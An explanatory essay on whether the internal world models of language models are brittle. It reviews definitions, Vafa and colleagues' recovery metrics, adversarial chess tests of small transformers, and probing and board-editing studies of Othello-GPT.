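# Whether the World Models Inside Language Models Are Brittle

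## What a world model in a language model is, and the claim that it is brittle

A language model is a program that predicts text. Much of the text it learns from describes some kind of world, such as a chess game, a trip across a city or the path of a planet. Some models trained only on such text develop an internal representation of the world it describes, which researchers call a world model. Many researchers think these world models are brittle, meaning that a model can score almost perfectly on its task and then fail sharply when the task or the situation changes, even though the rules of the world stay the same. Others think the experiments behind this claim support a narrower conclusion.

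### Some terms from machine learning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in specialized models, symbols such as chess moves. Its basic task is next-token prediction, which means using the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, using the numbers for the tokens before it. These numbers are the model's activations, and any representation the model has of the current situation would be found in them.

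Training adjusts the network's parameters, called weights, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probability. Pretraining is the first and largest round, usually on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a new and usually smaller dataset, often for a different task. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. The score is usually task accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct.

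### States, rules and a mapping

A chess transcript might begin 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6. Each side has moved a pawn two squares and brought out a knight. The transcript doesn't show the board, but a chess player who reads it knows where all 32 pieces stand and which moves are legal.

That knowledge has three parts. The first is a set of states, where a state is everything about the present situation that determines what can happen next. In chess, a state is the position of the pieces, whose turn it is and a few extras such as which side may still castle. The second is the set of transition rules, which fix the new state that follows from each legal move. The third is a mapping from what the reader has read to the current state. Much of the trouble turns out to be in this mapping, which is easy to overlook. The transcript 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5 has the same moves in another order and leads to the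 same board, so (draw rules aside) a correct mapping sends both transcripts to the same state. If a single move in one of them is changed, the mapping has to send them to different states.

A world model is a set of states, the rules for moving between them, and a mapping from text to the current state. This definition combines two formal descriptions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a world as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a world model as a set of states and a mapping from each input to its state. A chess rulebook supplies the states and the rules, but it is an open question whether a network trained only on game transcripts builds all three parts for itself.

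### Definitions in use

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that "world model" has no agreed definition. People who disagree about whether language models have world models are often disagreeing about what the term means.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a demanding definition of world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work". They must capture causes rather than just a large set of statistical associations, be efficient to use, and be relevant to the tasks at hand. She borrows a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, who ranks models by the questions they can answer, using the solar system as an example. The lowest is a look-up table of memorized answers to a fixed list of questions. A map of the planets shows which one is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be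 tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show that too. Only a gravitational simulator can predict how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Some of the world models that people claim to have found in language models, such as a rough layout of places in space, arise simply from which words tend to occur together, and Mitchell compares these to maps. She thinks a model's ability to keep track of who is doing what in a story might count as an orrery, and she knows of little evidence for anything like a simulator.

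In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations of some ...". Ordinary software can contain world models in this sense, such as the board inside a chess program or a database of people and their addresses, though the database would probably rank rather low on Andreas's scale. Marcus accepts that a world model may be incomplete, but it must be trustworthy and the system must update it as events unfold. He complains that nobody can point to the place in a language model where everything about a given person is stored.

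Li, Viégas and Wattenberg offer something an experimenter can check. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, start from a world w that gives rise to an input α(w), such as a transcript. The early layers of the network, f₁, turn this input into activations, and the later layers, f₂, turn the activations into an output. The network contains a world model M if there are two functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

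φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Reading M off the activations gives the same answer as reading it off the world. For chess, φ might return the piece on each square, and g would be a formula that recovers those pieces from the activations. Both functions have to be simple (g is often linear, a weighted sum), because a complicated enough g could compute the answer itself and would then reveal little about the network. The equality only has to hold approximately.

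The definition still lets in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function could read M straight from the input. It is emergent only if no equally simple function could read M from the output. If one could, the training task would have more or less forced the network to represent M. A world model is causal if some aspect of the output can be computed from M alone. Their example is a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favorable. When the experimenters held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and at one, it wrote positive ones. A world model may also be local, meaning that it holds only for some kinds of input. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

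They deliberately leave out transition rules, so a network could satisfy their definition by encoding every chess position correctly without having a general way to work out what a move would do to it. But they are strict about accuracy. A program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position from a stored list of move sequences would make no mistakes, but Li and colleagues would not say that it has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues (2024) judge a model by its outputs alone. By their definition, a model recovers the world if the sequences it can generate are exactly the valid ones, so a complete look-up table would pass.

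One well-known case shows how the definitions can lead to different conclusions. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the locations of cities are linearly readable from the activations of language models, and wrote that such models learn "literal world models". Marcus replied, in *muddles about models*, that a correlation with location is not a map. He quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had noticed that the recovered map put a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis thought it very unlikely that the system would use a misplaced position if asked how far that city is from a correctly placed one, and he took this as a sign that it makes no use of the map. Li and colleagues are much friendlier to this kind of research, but they too think it would take more work to show that the network had learned a map, because counts of which words occur near each other already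 contain a rough linear map of the world.

### Other things that go by the same name

Most recent news about "world models" concerns systems built to simulate the physical world, rather than anything inside a language model. Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026) describes a wave of such products, and Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* (2025) presents these systems as a rival to language models and names Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and Google's robotics researchers among those building them. In an influential early version, *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber divided a game-playing agent into a large network that learns to model the agent's surroundings and a small controller that learns to act with the network's help. Engineers know where the world model is in such a design because they built it as a separate part.

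These simulators can be brittle too. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that planning with visual world models succeeds much less often after even mild changes to the images, and uses the word "brittle" for this. That result concerns systems that plan from pictures, so it is not evidence about what forms inside a network trained on text.

A language model can also be used as a simulator. Someone describes a situation and an action, asks the model to write what happens next, and passes the answer to a planning program. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this a language-only world model. It cites a case in which the relatively small LLaMA-33B, used this way, made better plans than GPT-4 did by reasoning step by step, and it warns that errors accumulate as the simulated sequence gets longer. Here the predicted state is part of the model's output. A model might describe a state correctly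 without having a stable internal representation of it, or represent the state well and describe it badly, so its success or failure as a simulator is weak evidence about what its activations represent. From here on, "world model" means one a network has learned internally, unless the text says otherwise.

### Three failures that pass for one

The worry about brittleness is older than large language models. Mitchell recalls a network that learned to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in its training photographs of malignant lesions. Another system played the video game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels, a change a human player would hardly have noticed. In both cases the network had learned a heuristic, a local rule that gives right answers in some situations without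 any understanding of what is happening.

Errors are harder to diagnose in language models. Marcus reports a game in which ChatGPT moved its queen through a knight, even though it could correctly explain that a queen may not jump over other pieces. At least three different faults could cause such an error.

The model may not represent the state at all. In that case, its activations don't encode where the knight is, and it picks moves that resemble those in similar-looking games. Marcus explains the error this way. He thinks a model can rely on memorized sequences in the opening but goes wrong in the middle game, where there are billions of possible positions.

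The model may also represent the state but not use it reliably. For example, the activations may encode the knight's position, but the computation that picks the move draws on it weakly or confuses it with something else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert if an outside observer can decode it but the model does not use it. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also works outside the context in which it arose.

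Their experiment shows that a model can encode a structure without being able to use it reliably. They assigned unrelated common words to the cells of a grid and gave four open-weight models (which anyone can download) a long random walk from word to neighboring word. The models' activations came to mirror the layout of the grid. Then they added a few examples of a simple rule, such as "go two cells down", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. On a 4-by-4 grid, the models were right only about 40 percent of the time. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75 percent, so failure to pick up the rule cannot fully explain the errors. Leading reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, had some success at such tasks but were still unreliable.

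The remaining possibility is that the model uses the state for one task but does not reuse it in another. A model might track the board well enough to play legal moves but be unable to answer other questions about the same board. Marcus conjectured that ChatGPT would not reliably say how many white bishops were left if asked 37 moves into a game. The 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues studies this failure by fine-tuning models on new tasks in the same world. It reports models that do very well at their original task, such as predicting the orbits of planets, but fail to build on the underlying state when they learn the new one.

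All of these problems look from the outside like a model that does not understand chess. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the activations or change the task in a carefully chosen way. Much of the literature uses "brittle" for whichever problem its method detects.

### The argument

The case for brittleness has four premises.

1. Near-perfect accuracy on a task does not show that a model tracks the state.
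2. Tests that look past accuracy find that models track the state poorly.
3. Poor tracking makes models fail when the task or the situation changes.
4. What holds in small models trained for one purpose also holds in large language models.

If all of this is true, the world models inside large language models are brittle.

The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues is the main source for every part of the claim except its extension to large models. It covers navigation, Othello and logic puzzles. In each domain, it reports models that do well on existing tests but badly on new ones that check more directly whether a model distinguishes different states and recognizes when two histories lead to the same state. The paper explicitly links this problem to failure: "Such incoherence creates fragility". In the best-known example, transformers trained on directions for Manhattan taxi rides chose legal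 turns nearly all the time, but their performance broke down when the experimenters forced detours.

These transformers learned only from sequences of turns. Public accounts of the work tended to leave that out. MIT EECS's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) announced that "even the best-performing large language models" do not form a true model of the world and its rules. People usually bring the premise about large models into the debate this way, without defending it separately.

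Someone can accept one premise and reject the next. For example, they could agree that accuracy can be a misleading measure and still believe that most accurate models track the state. The causal premise is harder to establish than it may look, because an unfamiliar situation could cause both the poor score on a state-tracking test and the failure on the task, without either causing the other. "Tracks the state" is also ambiguous. If a test shows that a model does not use its state reliably, a reader might wrongly conclude that the model has no state.

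### Who holds it and who doubts it

Marcus goes further than the conclusion requires. He says that language models lack world models altogether, with a possible exception for Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on Othello games, so on his view there is strictly speaking nothing to be brittle. His evidence comes from large commercial systems, so he doesn't need to extrapolate from small ones. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher, whom he cites, got illegal chess moves out of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 after four and six moves. o3 is now an old system, but in July 2026 a blogger who signs as jonathan (2026) reported in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* that leading models still made illegal moves. A chatbot wrote the post's summary, so the post deserves little weight. Marcus does still have to infer from illegal moves that a model has no internal representation of the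 board.

Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the world models of language models "remain brittle", citing the systems' tendency to fall back on familiar real-world physics. It bases this judgment on the systems' answers, without examining their activations. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University attributes the success of language models largely to approximate retrieval from a vast memorized store.

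Mitchell is more guarded, and concludes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that there is not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models. She accepts that there is some for small transformers in narrow domains such as Othello, chess and mazes, but suspects that large collections of heuristics account for much of what these systems can do. A similar reliance on heuristics, she says, may explain why today's language models still fail in novel situations. She adds that today's models are clearly much less brittle than earlier networks, and that people probably also rely on a mix of heuristics and abstract models.

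On the other side, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has claimed that a network which learns to predict text well acquires "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and the people in it. A reply to Marcus on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, questions the standard of comparison, arguing that people too have only messy patterns of thought that approximate a formal world model when they work well. To make the point, the author put some of Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old. The essay dates from the time of GPT-3, but *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still calls the dispute central to the field.

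Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) make the most direct challenge in *World Modeling in Transformers*, accepting that the failures are real but disputing their cause. They examined the internals of one of the Manhattan taxi models and report that it contains a highly faithful map of the city. They argue that the model fails because it sometimes loses track of its position on that map. Instead of asking whether a network has a world model, they propose asking which parts of world modeling it does, how well it does each, and under what conditions the parts work together. If they are right, a model can fail on a detour even though its map is sound, and the second and third premises need at least to be restated.

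## Why near-perfect prediction can leave the state unrecovered

The argument for brittleness starts from the premise that near-perfect accuracy on a task does not show that a model tracks the state. The 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues makes this precise for one simple kind of world. A model there can predict next moves almost perfectly without tracking the state at all, even though perfect prediction would mean it had recovered the rules.

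### Finite automata and recovery

The simple kind of world is a finite automaton. It has finitely many states, including a starting state, and in every state each move leads to exactly one next state. An illegal move leads to a reject state, where no further move is legal. Many board games fit this description, and so does driving across a city if a state is an intersection plus a destination and a move is a turn.

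Let W(q) be the set of all move sequences, of any length, that are legal from state q. Let M(s) be the set of continuations that the model can generate with more than zero probability after a history s. The model recovers the automaton if

M(s) = W(q) for every state q and every history s that leads to q.

In other words, the model must be able to continue any history in every legal way and in no illegal way.

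Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if, after every legal history, it gives some probability to every legal next move and none to any illegal one. Recovery implies this condition because a single move is a sequence of length one. The converse holds because a longer sequence is legal exactly when each of its moves is legal at the point where it comes, and the model can generate the sequence exactly when each move gets some probability at that point. A model that meets the condition can therefore generate every legal sequence and no illegal ones.

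The usual next-token test, which measures how often a model's most probable next move is legal, checks much less than the proof requires. It checks only the top move, so a model can score 100 percent while ruling out some legal moves or giving a little probability to illegal ones. It also covers only a sample of histories, and in practice scores only come close to 100 percent. The Manhattan taxi models' scores round to 100 percent, but none is perfect, so the proof does not apply to them.

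### A predictor that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues use a made-up game, cumulative Connect-4, to show that a model can score almost perfectly without coming close to recovering the world.

The board is an upright grid with seven columns and n rows. Two players take turns dropping a disk into a column, where it falls to the lowest free place. The game ends only when the board is full, and nobody wins. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full.

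A predictor that always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 uses no information about the board, yet its guess is certain to be legal as long as no column is full. With 1,000 rows, a column can have 1,001 heights (0 to 1,000 disks), and only one of them makes it full. The share of states with no full column is therefore (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3 percent. On a taller board, the share would be even higher with the same predictor.

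In most states, all seven columns are open, so looking one move ahead cannot distinguish these states. The next move gives information about the board only in the rare states where a column is full, which are also the only states where the predictor can go wrong.

A board with two columns and two rows is small enough to check by hand. Compare the empty board with a board that has one disk in column 1. Both allow the same next moves, 1 and 2. They differ in how much room is left in column 1, which can take two more disks on the empty board but only one more on the other. To tell the boards apart, a sequence has to put a second disk into column 1. Before that last disk, the sequence must contain one other disk for column 1 and may contain zero, one or two disks for column 2. That gives exactly six sequences:

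11, 121, 211, 1221, 2121, 2211.

The sequence 121, for example, is legal from the empty board and fills column 1. If column 1 already holds a disk, the first move fills it, the second goes into column 2, and the third is illegal. The other five sequences work the same way, with every move legal on both boards until the last one.

The two-column version of the board-blind predictor gives each column a probability of 1/2. It gives each of the six sequences the same probability on both boards, so it detects none of the six differences. On larger boards, differences can take many more moves to appear. Vafa and colleagues show one pair of boards for which the shortest distinguishing sequence has 4 moves and the longest they count has 30. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards.

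### From a theorem to two kinds of score

The idea behind the example comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the late 1950s about formal languages. Two histories belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The theorem implies that a finite automaton's language has finitely many such groups, and that the smallest automaton for that language has one state for each group. So for any two states of this smallest automaton, some continuation is legal from one but not the other. The theorem doesn't limit how long that continuation is, and a test that looks one move ahead can only separate states whose legal next moves differ.

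Vafa and colleagues therefore look at what they call the Myhill-Nerode boundary. For two states q₁ and q₂, the boundary B(q₁, q₂) contains every sequence that is legal from q₁ and becomes illegal from q₂ only at its last move. The six sequences above are the boundary when q₁ is the empty board and q₂ is the board with one disk. If the two boards are swapped, the boundary is empty, because every sequence that is legal with a disk already in column 1 is also legal on the empty board.

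A model has a boundary of its own. For two histories s₁ and s₂, let B′(s₁, s₂) contain the shortest continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Also let D(q₁, q₂) be the set of all sequences, short or long, that are legal from q₁ and not from q₂, and let D′(s₁, s₂) be the set of all those that the model accepts after s₁ and not after s₂. Two scores compare the model with the world:

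boundary recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ D′(s₁, s₂)| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

boundary precision = |B′(s₁, s₂) ∩ D(q₁, q₂)| / |B′(s₁, s₂)|

Recall is the share of real differences that appear in the model's behavior. Precision is the share of differences in the model's behavior that are real. The board-blind predictor accepts everything after every history, so D′ is empty and its recall on the two boards is 0 out of 6.

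The distinction metrics apply precision and recall to pairs of histories that lead to different states. The compression metric uses pairs that lead to the same state, such as the two chess openings that reach the same board by different move orders. These pairs have no real differences to recall, so only precision applies. The model scores 1 on a pair if it treats the two histories alike, which leaves its boundary empty, and 0 if it accepts even one continuation after the first history that it rejects after the second.

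A model needs to do well on both compression and distinction. The board-blind predictor would get a perfect compression score because it treats all histories alike, including those it should keep apart. A model that treated every history as a new situation could separate all the histories it should and still fail compression every time.

The number of continuations grows exponentially with length, so Vafa and colleagues work with samples instead of checking them all. For compression, they sample 30 complete continuations of the first history from the model and check whether it also accepts each one after the second. More samples could only reveal more failures, so the published scores are upper bounds. For distinction recall, they compute the true boundary for continuations of up to five moves.

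These scores show differences that the next-token test misses. For example, two Othello models that look similar on older tests get compression scores of 0.98 and 0.00. Scores can also drop when the test looks further ahead. The taxi model trained on random routes scores 100 percent on compression with continuations of one move, but 50 percent with the full boundary.

Compression is also a very strict test. Suppose a model nearly always treats two histories alike, but at each move has one chance in a thousand of accepting a turn after one history and not after the other. Thirty continuations of 50 moves allow 1,500 chances for such an error. If the errors are independent, the model will avoid them all only about 22 percent of the time. A low compression score can therefore mean that the model confuses the state from the start, or that it makes rare errors over many moves.

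### What counts as accepting a continuation

The definitions above depend on which continuations a model can generate. A trained language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so strictly speaking it can generate any continuation. Vafa and colleagues therefore set a threshold, ε, and count a continuation as accepted only if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above ε. They use ε = 0.01 for their main results.

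Any such cutoff turns small differences in probability into complete disagreements. If a legal turn has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another, the model accepts it after the first and rejects it after the second. The model then fails the compression test, although its two predictions are almost the same.

A probability cutoff can also misclassify legal moves that players rarely choose. A model trained on games between strong players learns that they hardly ever give away a queen for nothing, so it gives such a move a very low probability even though the move is legal. The move then falls below the cutoff and is counted as one the model rejects. This happens less often with a model trained on random games, because random play doesn't avoid bad moves.

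The scores depend heavily on the threshold. For the taxi model trained on random routes, compression is 0.16 at ε = 0.10, 0.46 at 0.01, 0.79 at 0.0001 and 0.99 at one in a million. (The 0.46 comes from a smaller run than the 50 percent above.) But a very low threshold accepts nearly everything, and at one in a million the model's distinction recall drops to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model fails at every threshold they tried, which is correct in the sense that it never gets all three scores right. But at 0.0001 it scores 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on distinction recall, which looks much less like a failure to learn the city.

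They also tried other rules, such as accepting the model's top few tokens, and again no model recovered the world. This finding therefore doesn't depend on one choice of cutoff, although a model's compression score can change with the cutoff.

### Forcing illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by testing for something weaker than recovery. They call a model sound if the move it picks is legal after every legal history that leaves at least one legal move, regardless of what other moves it would have accepted. They also chose soundness because it is at least possible in theory. A 1967 result by E. Mark Gold implies that no method can in general learn from samples alone to produce all the valid sequences and only those, even when the world is a finite automaton.

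One counterexample is enough to prove that a model is unsound, so Balogh and Jelasity built programs that search for one in chess. The model plays Black against an attacking program that may only make legal moves. The attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or declares the game over when it isn't.

The strongest attack looks one reply ahead. For every legal move a that White could make after the history s, the program computes

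score(a) = the highest probability that the model gives to any illegal reply after s followed by a,

and it plays the move with the highest score. The other attacks are less direct. One plays the legal move that the model considers least likely, which is the method Vafa and colleagues used for their worst detours, and another simply moves at random. As a friendly baseline, White can also play the legal move that the model itself considers most likely.

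Balogh and Jelasity attacked 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each. They trained them on six collections of games, three of them random (500,000, 2 million and 10 million games) and three made up of games by people or strong chess programs. On each collection they used four training methods, including ordinary next-token prediction. Every model then played 1,000 games from openings taken from its own training data. Some results for the models with ordinary next-token training are:

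| Training games | Legal moves on unseen games | Games in which random play by White caused a failure | Games in which the strongest attack caused a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human | 99.9% | 10.7% | just under 39% |
| 16 million human, after 30 random moves by each side | not reported | 49.5% | 86.4% |

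The contrast is clearest in the model trained on 10 million random games. Only about one in 700 of its moves on unseen games was illegal, but it failed in 17 percent of games when White played the moves the model ranked highest. The strongest attack made it fail in 97 percent. None of the 24 models was sound. Another 24 models that used a LLaMA-based transformer design instead did slightly worse.

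This model's result is less dramatic than it looks, for two reasons. About half of the successful attacks made it wrongly announce the end of the game rather than play an illegal move, which was the main error for most other models. Also, failure under an attack that searches for the worst case is little evidence of how often a model would fail in ordinary use. The attack shows that the model hasn't learned the rules exactly, but it could still track the board well most of the time.

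### Training data and game length

More training data made the models harder to beat, whatever the type of games or training method. Vafa and colleagues had found that models trained on random sequences recover more of the world than models trained on realistic ones. But in the chess experiments with next-token training, the model trained on human games looked far sounder than any model trained on random games.

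Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this model was staying close to familiar positions because it tended to play good moves. To check, they started games with random legal moves that were not in the training data. The strongest attack succeeded in 67 percent of games after 10 random moves by each side, 79 percent after 20 and 86 percent after 30. They concluded that the model has not captured the true abstract rules.

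The drop is large, but the model trained on human games still failed less often than the one trained on 10 million random games. It was trained on more games, and it had fewer chances to make a mistake because the games it played were much shorter. Against a White player that moved at random, its games lasted about 50 moves after the opening on average, compared with 107 for the other model.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Recovery requires a model to accept every legal move, including bad ones, which are common in random games, while soundness only requires the model to choose a legal move. When Balogh and Jelasity compared the moves that each model accepts at the 0.01 threshold, they also found that models trained on random games matched the rules more closely.

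Balogh and Jelasity also tried to teach the rules more directly by training some models to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves instead of predicting the next move played. When trained on the 10 million random games, these models lasted longer against the strongest attack, 81 moves on average instead of 52, but they still failed in 99 percent of games. Many broke down suddenly when a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models have no abstract picture of the board, since the rules of chess don't change after move 150. A simpler explanation could be that these transformers learn a separate code for each position in the sequence, and codes beyond the training length get no training. The LLaMA-style models represent sequence position differently, and some of them could still find legal moves after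 that point. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the difference in how position is represented.

### Boards that probes can read

In the same experiments, Balogh and Jelasity tested whether errors about the board cause illegal moves. They fitted probes to the last layer of each model. A probe is a small predictor trained to read some quantity from a model's activations, here the piece on each square. They also trained half of the models jointly with a probe, hoping that learning to predict the board would make them play more soundly. The joint probes read the board almost perfectly in the models trained on large datasets, but the models were hardly any sounder.

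One of the attacks chose White's moves to make the probe as wrong as possible about the board. It misled the probe, but it was usually a weak attack and sometimes caused fewer failures than the friendly baseline. In the models with large datasets, at most 19 percent of the illegal moves it provoked would have been legal on the board that the probe read. So in most cases the probe had enough of the board right to rule out the illegal move that the model played.

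Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probes extract has little causal influence on most models' moves. The evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it for the whole network, because their probes read only the last layer, where the model has nearly finished choosing its move. An earlier layer might use a board representation that the last-layer probe captures only indirectly.

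### Which part failed

All of this evidence except the probes comes from the models' outputs. Beckmann and colleagues object that outputs can't show which internal part is at fault, for example whether the taxi model has a wrong map or has a correct map but the wrong position on it.

They tested this objection on the compression metric, using the taxi model trained on random routes. For 146 pairs of routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, they decoded the current intersection from the model's activations at the end of each route. The decoded intersection was correct for both routes in all 146 pairs, including the 94 that failed the compression test. The model therefore appears to represent the two routes in each failed pair as ending in the same place, even though a failure would naturally be taken to mean that it does not.

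The failures arose later, while the model was processing the continuation. Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, even though both routes still decoded to the right intersection in 99.8 percent of cases. Over the seven distances tested, lower compression was associated with more illegal moves (a correlation of −0.957). So the metric detects a real weakness in this model but doesn't show where it arises. Decoding is limited too, because it doesn't show that the model uses the intersection it encodes.

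Even perfect outputs would not show how a transformer represents the state internally. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that training on next tokens alone does not guarantee that a transformer's final activations summarize everything about the past that matters for the future. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it does not need to keep a running summary. For example, the two small Connect-4 boards allow the same next moves, so a perfect predictor could have identical final activations for both and recount the disks from the transcript at every turn. It would satisfy the definition of recovery without a compact record of the state in those activations.

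One response is to measure compression and distinction inside the network. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studies transformers that write out intermediate steps, and compares the sets of neurons, N and N′, that two prompts activate. If the prompts lead to the same state, compression is the overlap |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|. If they lead to different states, distinction is 1 minus that overlap. A high compression score would show that the two prompts activate mostly the same neurons, but not that the network's answer depends on those neurons.

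## Information a model encodes and information it uses

Researchers train probes on a model's activations to find out whether it tracks the board in a game. They then edit the activations to see whether the model's moves change, which tests whether it uses what it tracks. They developed much of this method on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from transcripts.

### Othello-GPT and its two training sets

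Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change to the player's color. A transcript lists only the squares the players chose, so to find a disc's color, a reader has to work out every capture that affected it.

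In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the same eight-layer network on two sets of games: a championship set of about 112,000 games between people trying to win, and a synthetic set of 20 million games of random legal moves. In both cases, the network received only the moves, not the rules or the board.

On games outside its training data, the synthetic model's top move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship model and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To check for memorization, Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a model on a set without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so memorized transcripts alone can't explain its play.

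### Training a probe

To look for the board inside the network, Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran the trained network on partial games. They saved the 512 numbers that each layer computes for the latest move and used a simple program to work out the true board. They then trained a probe to predict the contents of each square from those numbers and tested it on examples it had not seen. The network's own weights stayed fixed.

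A linear probe for one square computes

p = softmax(Wx),

where x is the list of 512 activations and W is a table of weights. The product Wx gives three scores, for black, white and empty, and softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only W. A nonlinear probe has an extra step:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. The best layer gave these results:

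| Share of squares the probe got right | Untrained network | Championship model | Synthetic model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 73.3% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| Nonlinear probe | 74.6% | 90.6% | 98.3% |

### Baselines

Even a network with random weights passes on some information about earlier moves, which may help explain the untrained network's high scores. A square outside the center is occupied exactly when someone has played there, so information about earlier moves helps a probe tell which squares are empty. On average, about 53 percent of squares are empty, so a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the color of each disc at random would get about 76 percent right.

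The linear probes hardly improve on that, even for the trained models. The nonlinear probes do much better on the trained models but not on the untrained network, which suggests they detect something those models learned in training. The nonlinear probes get about one square wrong per board for the synthetic model and about six for the championship model.

A powerful probe might compute or memorize the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations, and comparison with an untrained network doesn't fully rule this out. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. For a probe that reads parts of speech, the control task gives each word a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them, so one that does well has enough capacity to make its score on the real labels hard to interpret.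 A trustworthy probe does much better on the real labels than on the random ones. The Othello and chess studies rely mainly on comparisons with untrained networks and on simple probes that have little capacity to compute or memorize the answer.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes did badly because the experimenters had chosen the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same synthetic model to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the current player. These probes got up to 99.6 percent of squares right, while their linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached only 75 percent.

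The two sets of labels carry the same information if you know whose turn it is, but a weighted sum can't convert one into the other. A black disc counts as "mine" when Black is the current player and as "yours" when White is. To detect black discs, the probe would have to give the "mine" signal a positive weight on Black's turns and a negative weight on White's, but its weights are fixed.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found the same linear code, with probe accuracy rising from 90.8 percent in the first layer to 99.5 percent in later ones. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the probing to seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. It concludes that all seven learn the board's layout when they learn to play, and that their board features are highly similar.

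Failed probes may matter as much to the debate about brittleness as successful ones. A low probe score can mean that the information is missing, or only that the experimenter looked for it in the wrong form. Othello-GPT, for example, had a simple linear representation of the board, although for a while the best evidence indicated that it did not.

### Editing the board

A successful probe has a different weakness, since it does not show whether the rest of the network uses the information. For example, probes can recover a good deal about which squares are occupied from the untrained network's activations, yet nearly all of that network's moves are illegal. Later layers of a trained network may also ignore information that a probe can read.

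Causal interventions test whether the network uses the information. Li, Hopkins and colleagues gave the synthetic model a partial game and chose one disc to change from black to white or the reverse. They then adjusted the activations x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board they wanted and α is the size of the step. Training a probe changes its weights to fit the activations, while this procedure keeps the probe fixed and changes the activations. After editing one layer, they let the network compute the next and edited that too, because later layers also draw on information from earlier moves that still reflects the old board.

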